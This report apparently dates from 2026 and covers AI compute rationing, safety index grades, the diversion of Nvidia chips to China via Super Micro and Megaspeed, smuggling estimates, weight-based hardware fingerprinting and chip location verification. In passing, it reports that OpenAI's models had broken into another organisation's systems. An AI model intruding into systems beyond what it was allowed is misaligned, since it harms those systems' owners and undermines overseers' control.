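Much of the visible rationing in 2026 affected customers, including Claude's usage limits and the closure of Sora. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra. OpenAI wanted to preserve capacity for existing subscribers, as Moonshot had less than two months earlier.

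OpenAI had introduced its compute-intensive new monitoring only weeks before it closed those subscriptions, and had said it would not charge customers for the extra compute. It evidently did not treat monitoring as the first thing to cut when chips ran short. This evidence is weaker if OpenAI uses separate clusters for research and for customers, because switching off the monitoring might then not have let it serve many more people.

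Safety researchers may also have fared better than in 2023. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems before other research, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. But the engineering needed to secure each workload had held up the move, so going first does not mean getting more chips. The large American developers do not regularly publish how much compute their safety teams receive, so outsiders learn about a shortage mainly when somebody resigns and complains, as Leike did.

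Some safety researchers think they need their company to have plenty of chips. In *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay, Sam Bowman of Anthropic argued that the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it could not find enough compute, so staying close to the frontier was perhaps its top priority for now, within the limits of its safety policy. Bowman is right that some experiments require leading models. But his argument also gives a company that cares about safety a reason to race for chips and customers, and Superalignment's experience shows that a company can win that race without giving the chips to its safety team.

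### Compute and safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison across companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about against fixed standards, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and chose how to weigh the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

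The table gives results overall and for two of the six domains. "Risk assessment" covers the developer's own tests and those it lets outsiders run. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents and military use. The descriptions of chip supply are approximate.

| Company | Chip supply | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large, but short in spring 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
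| OpenAI | Very large | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Very large | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Very large | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Small | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Medium, short by its own account | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | Very large | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Small, disputed | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Small, but free to buy | F (0.33) | F | F |

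The five companies with the most chips average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because only three of the 126 ways to choose five of the nine companies give an average as high as 1.78.

But those five are also the five American companies. Any other difference between American developers and the rest, such as local regulation, the habit of publishing safety policies, or the number of experienced safety researchers they can hire, could produce the same gap. The index includes no American company with few chips and no Chinese company with plenty, so it cannot separate the effect of chips from that of country. Commercial success could also explain both the chips and the better grades, since a company with a popular product can afford more chips and more safety staff. With only nine companies and several possible causes, the grades cannot show that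 having more chips makes developers safer.

The differences among the American companies are more informative. Anthropic scored two points above xAI, a wider gap than the one between the two group averages. xAI runs one of the world's largest AI data centres, in Memphis, yet it finished below Z.ai and Alibaba. The index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, though a company with that much hardware could have had both.

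Changes over time also fit the chip explanation poorly. xAI scored 1.23 in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and its score then nearly halved in a year when it was building a second data centre for more than half a million Nvidia chips. Meanwhile, Z.ai rose from 0.62 to 0.88 and DeepSeek from 0.37 to 0.47, despite export controls. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between the two editions, so small changes in score mean little, but xAI's fall is large.

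The index also measures many things that do not depend on compute. Writing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and publishing the rules a model should follow require no chips, yet Z.ai received a D-, an F and a D in the three domains that cover such matters. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than both Meta and xAI on current harms, the domain that depends most on how the models behave, though military contracts and publicised accidents may have lowered the American companies' grades there. Still, what the Chinese companies publish and how they are governed explain a good deal of their lower overall scores.

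The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor safety from poor transparency. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, including Z.ai, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer could test its models carefully and still lose marks on both.

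### Competition and management

Competition explains haste better than scarcity does. The Financial Times' sources attributed shorter tests to competition, and the companies' own policies also reflect it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits, and some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Giving every company more chips might even increase competitive pressure, since each could train its next model sooner. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", because each company now decides for itself when to slow down.

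American developers all face much the same competition but treat safety very differently, so most of that variation must come from the people who run them. Outside evaluators can limit these leaders' discretion only if they have enough access. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, OpenAI and Anthropic have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

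OpenAI's history separates the causes better than a comparison of nine companies can. It was short of chips in 2023 and again in 2026, and it faced strong competitors both times. In 2023 its executives refused chips to a safety team, but in 2026 they accepted a 20% surcharge on monitored work and delayed a model. By then its models had broken into another organisation's systems, and the company had reason to fear regulators and lawsuits. Scarcity forced OpenAI to ration its chips both times, but its executives decided how much of the shortage fell on safety work.

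## Super Micro and Megaspeed: what diverted chips hide from oversight

METR can assess OpenAI's largest training run because OpenAI agreed to give it access, and California can sue OpenAI over its models' misbehavior because the developer is known. When chips are diverted, outsiders don't know whom to ask. In two large cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, court papers and official statements trace the chips from the seller onward, but the records stop before linking them to an AI model.

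### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three men, two of whom worked for the company, with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the allegations, which prosecutors have yet to prove in court. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the company is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators. According to Fortune (2026), the servers contained Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell-generation B200 chips.

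Prosecutors say the scheme began with ordinary purchase orders from a Southeast Asian company they call Company-1, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro could see the customer's name, the size of the orders and documents naming Company-1 as the final user. Prosecutors allege that these documents were false and that the defendants helped prepare them. If so, Super Micro's compliance staff were checking paperwork that their own colleagues had helped falsify, and know-your-customer checks work badly under those conditions.

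The size of the orders was harder to disguise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at about 80,000 chips and cites prosecutors' claim that Company-1 could neither store nor use so many. At the rate Sastry and colleagues give for H100s, 80,000 chips would draw at least 100 megawatts and need a very large data centre. Asking Company-1 where its electricity came from might have revealed the problem without an inspection of the hardware. A lack of power would not have proved smuggling, though, because the licensed H200s in Hong Kong were also waiting for power.

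Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Governments could see this part of the journey because it looked like lawful trade. A logistics company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the seller nor the US government had a truthful record of this last leg.

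Prosecutors give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. If those servers held the same mix of chips as the rest, this would be about 16,000 chips, compared with the 20,000 that Moonshot reportedly used to train Kimi K3. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the full $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

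In August 2025 Super Micro audited the stock that Company-1 was supposed to be holding, and the Commerce Department also made an inspection. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants and their partners deceived Super Micro's auditors and tried to deceive government inspectors about whether the servers were there. By then the spring shipments had been gone for about three months. Even without any deception, an inspector visiting a warehouse would have learned little about the servers' use, because a server in storage isn't running anything.

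The alleged conspirators discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses in encrypted messages, so prosecutors presumably know where some of the servers went. But in their public summary, prosecutors did not name any Chinese buyer or describe what anyone ran on the machines. The buyers may not have been AI developers. In another case that Epoch AI lists, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. That order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

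### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. Epoch AI believes it is not the Company-1 of the indictment. It owned data centres in Southeast Asia, and Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, describes it as central to supplying Chinese firms with computing power from Malaysia. Renting out chips like this was generally lawful until November 2026. The authorities therefore had to find out whether Megaspeed's chips had been moved to China, which a rental contract with a Chinese customer would not have shown.

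The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

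Nvidia had unusually good information about Megaspeed's hardware. Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in equipment worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than the company had imported, a difference of more than a third.

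Smuggling would explain the gap, but the missing chips could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. The evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker than in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors have made specific allegations that they will have to defend in court.

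Nvidia confirmed the existence and ownership of the 86,000 chips it did find. But a catalogue of servers does not show who is renting them or what models the renters are training, so Nvidia could have accounted for every chip without learning anything about safety.

Nvidia's ban may have achieved little. Chris McGuire, the advocate of tighter controls who commented on DeepSeek V4, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He asked whether the ban had covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix, which the Commerce Department did not address in its statement. A private ban also binds only the supplier that imposes it, and Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed had reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia. Singapore also had trouble tracing the servers.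 It asked Washington for help but received little, two people familiar with the case told reporters.

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply them, which officials will refuse by default, Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would pass advanced chips to unauthorised users.

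Avoiding alerting a suspect can't explain most of the delay, because BIS agents had already visited Megaspeed in June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that the decision lay with the Commerce Department. The department has not explained why it waited. It had added no company to the list since October 2025, so the delay was not specific to Megaspeed.

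The scope of the listing is also in dispute. McGuire pointed out that the rule lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. The scope matters because many of the world's servers are assembled outside the United States.

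The US government has been more active in smaller cases. The Commerce and Justice Departments count 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. In one, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California supplier to send to China through Thailand (the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). In another, they charged four US residents in Florida with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally (the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

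### How outsiders estimate the number of diverted chips

Researchers can't directly count the chips that investigators have missed, so they work from known cases. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, excluding chips rented abroad.

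Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press reports of chips leaving the lawful supply chain, which together cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up nearly nine tenths of the total. The other cases are far smaller, including one of 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, according to a plea deal, and one of a student with six A100s.

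Epoch runs a simulation with a range of values for each uncertain quantity, but a single calculation with middling values comes out close to its result. Suppose that three quarters of Super Micro's chips and half of Megaspeed's missing ones reached China, along with everything in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch takes off roughly 20% for false or exaggerated reports and assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light:

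191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's own median with this method is 530,000. The estimate rises to 1.5 million if only 10% of smuggling is detected and falls to 190,000 if 80% is. Epoch's range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for almost all of the uncertainty. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than many other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. Its report puts the upper end of the plausible range for the detection rate at 80% in one place and 60% in another.

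Epoch's second estimate starts from the sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors in 2024, put at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, about 200 to 12,000, then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The evidence comes from The Wall Street Journal, which found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and The New York Times, which found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Sellers may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and two shops may be offering the same chips. The estimate has a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

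Epoch then averages the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the first. Epoch acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound from either set alone, so it is not a firm minimum.

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate covers both 2024 and 2025.

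| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three results agree quite well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed the structure of its vendor calculation from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three may be wrong in the same direction. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of the powerful Blackwell chips.

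Trade statistics offer another check, because if a country imports many more AI chips than its data centres contain, some of the chips have probably gone elsewhere. Comparing Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's catalogue applies this check to one company. For Malaysia, Fernholz cites an Epoch estimate that 275,000 Nvidia accelerators entered in 2024 and 2025. Running them all would take at least 340 megawatts at the H100's rate. Outsiders could compare that figure with the electricity that Malaysian AI data centres draw.

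A shortfall would at most suggest smuggling, because the statistics don't distinguish chips waiting for a building to be finished from chips that have been smuggled out. Even if every chip were present and running, Chinese customers could still be using many of them. The Malaysian figure may also be unreliable, because the article it comes from puts Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips at about two million, more than four times the number in Epoch's own report.

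### Traces of chips in published weights

All these methods track hardware towards China but lose track of it before anyone uses it. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, tried working backwards from finished models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents his evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, started their newest models on Blackwell chips.

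Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, which most developers use, divides this job among the chip's processing units, so the number of units determines where each random number lands in the model. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example. If 48 units share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

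Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 of these units, according to Tom's Hardware. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training then overwrites most of the random numbers, but some remain almost unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched for a seed and unit count that would reproduce these remaining numbers.

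He tried about six trillion combinations, so some would match by luck. He calculated that the best lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest match for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. He also confirmed the settings on weights he had kept out of the search, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

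DePue then tested real chips. An H100 reproduced the surviving numbers in DeepSeek-V3, and a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash exactly. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers. A rented GB200 matched all 13 rows he tested from Kimi K3. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

| Developer | Last model started on Hopper | First model started on Blackwell | Blackwell chips needed for training (DePue's best estimate) |
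|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

The sixth model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same seed as K3. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

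AMD's MI300X could leave the same pattern if someone switched off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash by comparing the exact values, and he considers it very unlikely for the other models. Disabling about half of an expensive chip would be odd, and the MI300X also needs a US licence for export to China.

A more serious objection is that the pattern identifies the chips that created the model's starting values, a step that takes very little computation. A developer could create those values on one machine and train the model on others. Moonshot may have done this with K3, which it reportedly trained on H200s, a Hopper chip. It may also have used both Hopper and Blackwell chips. That would fit the American allegation about GB300s, which are Blackwell chips.

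Independent support for the method is still limited. Tong's *SeedPrints* found that the random starting values leave a trace through every stage of training, which supports DePue's premise, but it identified seeds rather than chips. According to Soha's Vietnamese report, *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results. He did not name them, and their employers compete with the companies he studied. He published his code, but in mid-November the files lacked data for V4-Pro and K3.1 Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reported no comment from the companies.

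The matches are so strong that DePue is probably right about which chips the developers started on. They don't show whether smugglers supplied those chips, since the developers could have rented them in Thailand or Malaysia. The method is even less useful for older models. The H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same trace, so DePue's work can't show whether DeepSeek used any H100s for V3, even though US law treated the three chips very differently.

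DePue is not confident in his estimates of the number of chips, which are much less certain than his identification of the type. The estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250, while Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of around 12,000. Epoch counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so even 12,000 Blackwells would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 5% of Epoch's median for smuggled chips. If Epoch is roughly right, the users of at least 95% of the diverted compute remain unidentified.

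Regulators can't count on this technique in future, because it requires published weights and developers now know about it and can avoid leaving the trace. Regulators also can't infer much from a developer's silence about its hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site and found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them, though most of those models' developers presumably had nothing to hide.

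### What diversion costs safety oversight

When BIS licenses an H200 for China, it knows who is buying the chip and can attach conditions. It loses that knowledge and control when someone diverts a chip. The licences did not require buyers to test their models or report what they trained, which limits the immediate harm to safety. Diversion would do more harm if governments later made access to chips depend on safety tests, because a developer that wanted to avoid the tests could buy chips on the grey market instead.

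The size of the hidden stock also affects what outsiders can rule out. The servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, if they contained the same mix as the rest of Super Micro's sales to Company-1. Running at 40% of an H100's peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, more than any Chinese model had taken to train by October 2026, in about 100 days:

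10²⁶ ÷ (29,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.6 × 10⁶ seconds

Smugglers may have scattered the servers among many buyers, since one vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A developer would have to gather and connect thousands of chips for a training run of this size. But sales records would give an American official little help in finding out whether a Chinese developer could secretly train such a model. Nvidia's new tracking requirement may make it harder to lose track of chips, but it can't show where the chips that are already missing went.

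Diversion also makes it harder to respond to an accident or an attack. Suppose criminals are running Kimi K3 without safeguards to hack into hospitals. If they rent chips from an ordinary cloud company, investigators can ask the company for the customer's name and payment records, and the company can close the account. But the owner of a diverted cluster has reason to keep no records and to ignore an American request. Diversion adds to an existing problem, since criminals can also find uncooperative hosts with lawful chips.

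Diverted chips are hidden mainly from the United States and its partners. The Chinese government could probably find many of the large clusters if it wanted to, because the chips trade fairly openly in China. It can also require tests of any model offered to the Chinese public, whatever hardware the developer used.

This would be a serious problem if the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs and verify the limits by counting chips. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire stock of domestic chips. American negotiators could not check a Chinese declaration against their own sales records. Chinese companies would also hesitate to declare hardware that could get them or their suppliers prosecuted. An amnesty might produce a more accurate count, but it would reward people who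 broke the export rules.

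## Location verification: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Investigators in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases looked for chips by visiting buildings and counting servers. Congress is now close to requiring a cheaper safeguard that confirms an exported chip's rough location over a network. Nvidia already offers software that can help with this and plans to require many foreign cloud companies to use it. Such checks could make it harder to move new chips to China unnoticed, but a safety regulator would learn very little from them about the models running on those chips.

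### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. Its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message.

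The method relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each advanced chip. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip answered (attestation) and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one.

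The time taken sets a limit on the distance. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, as an engineer at the chip company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its number, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

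5 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 1,000 km

Suppose an exporter sold the chip to a data centre in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark, which rules out China. The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Each millisecond the chip spends producing its signature also adds 100 km to the limit.

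A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to answer could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the landmark, even right beside it if the network is congested. The owner can also delay the answer on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore accepts a fast reply as evidence that a chip is near a landmark, but not a slow one as evidence that the chip is outside a forbidden country.

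Officials could still use slow replies to decide what to investigate. AI Frontiers points out that a very slow reply may leave most of the globe as a possible location, which would itself look suspicious. IAPS suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual response time, though a data centre switching internet providers could cause the same change.

Distance limits are less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the landmarks. The 2026 tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* placed a rented V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, within 270 km of its declared site, and a B200 within 44 km. The B200's result was more precise because it had more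 landmarks nearby.

The system would be cheap compared with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that developing the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would cost under $1 million and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It credits these figures to the IAPS paper, but that paper's summary gives a much lower figure of under $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. The lower figure may assume a smaller network. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 500 H200s at $25,000 each.

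A well-equipped attacker could still defeat the check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel are testing whether a chip's physical quirks could identify it more reliably than a stored key.

### Inspections, registries and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compared delay-based checks with other methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. Their ratings for the six location-related methods are below. "Similar" means that officials or industry already use something close to the method.

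| Method | Effectiveness | Already in use? | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Low | Similar | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | High | Yes | Invasive |
| Inspections by fixed video camera | Medium | Similar | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Similar | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | No | Relatively invasive |
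| Delay-based verification | High | No | Not invasive |

The paper's ratings are judgements, and no one has tested the methods against real smugglers. A high rating means a method is hard to evade for a range of adversaries, from small brokers to state-linked organisations. A high rating seems generous for delay-based verification, because the paper describes ways around it. The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is where prosecutors say Super Micro's servers disappeared. Its main advantages are that it can check every connected chip frequently and without anyone travelling.

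On-site inspectors can learn more, but they will visit only a few sites. They compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with official records, which must be accurate. People can also deceive inspectors, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine the labels for tampering and check that the equipment works. They would reserve visits for risky exports and for sites where a cheaper check has found something odd.

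The idea of inspecting chips by video comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands in Iraq. For chips, an auditor could watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee carrying a camera around the building. AI-generated video is now good enough that it could undermine both methods, so the auditor would make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

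The IAEA's early monitoring system relied heavily on routine inspections of known facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Chip inspections have the same weakness, because a company could pass every check at a declared data centre while running other chips at a site inspectors didn't know about.

BIS could make random return requests instead of inspecting chips on site. It would choose a few serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had moved them to China would struggle to get them back in time. Officials would examine the chips and return them, and could lend the owner replacements in the meantime.

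Even a small number of requests could expose large-scale diversion. Suppose that all of the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed had left the country. They made up about 37% of the chips the company had imported, so the chance that ten random requests would all fall on chips it still had would be:

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

Officials would have had about a 99% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If a company had moved only 1% of its chips, officials would need to make about 300 requests to have a 95% chance. For a large company, the number of requests needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on how many chips the company has.

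The burden on honest owners should be modest, because data centres already replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Newer Blackwell systems may be harder to take apart, since some connect 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a counterfeit chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

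Return requests would work best with a registry, a central list of each chip's serial number and owner. BIS does not have one. IAPS compares the idea to mobile phones, whose identification numbers let a network refuse a handset reported stolen. With a registry, officials would know which chips should be responding and would notice if 5,000 of them stopped, though the registry could not locate chips by itself. Keeping it accurate would require foreign companies to report resales, and some governments may not make them do so.

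### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a matching bill in the House on 15 May. Between those dates, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to most countries. White House adviser David Sacks called for a "trust but verify" approach to preventing diversion, according to AI Frontiers. Location checks suited that approach because they were meant to catch smuggling without restricting sales to whole countries.

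The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. The version that Avellar and Grunewald quote required location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect. Delay-based verification would qualify, but the bill did not require it.

By November the Senate had added the Chip Security Act to its version of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. It had also added the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the provisions, and the Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Scrutiny of Nvidia's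 dealings with Megaspeed added to the pressure.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. Congressional leaders needed no further approvals after his, people familiar with the talks told Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. His agreement was important because Nvidia had led a successful effort in 2025 to remove a different chip bill from the defence package. The Act was still not law on 5 December because both chambers had yet to pass the final package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

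The Act's effect will depend largely on how the Commerce Department applies it. According to Eastland, the department must require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that can prevent diversion by tracking their location or monitoring inventory. A strict rule might require chips to send signed replies to landmarks that their owner does not control, while a looser one might accept software that counts a customer's chips and relies on the customer to report where they are.

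### From opt-in software to a requirement

Nvidia began with a voluntary system. In December 2025, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that the company had privately demonstrated software that could show which country a chip was in, which customers could install as an optional update. Nvidia then announced a monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data centres to spot overheating, errors and wasted capacity. The service could show an honest operator where its chips were, but Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

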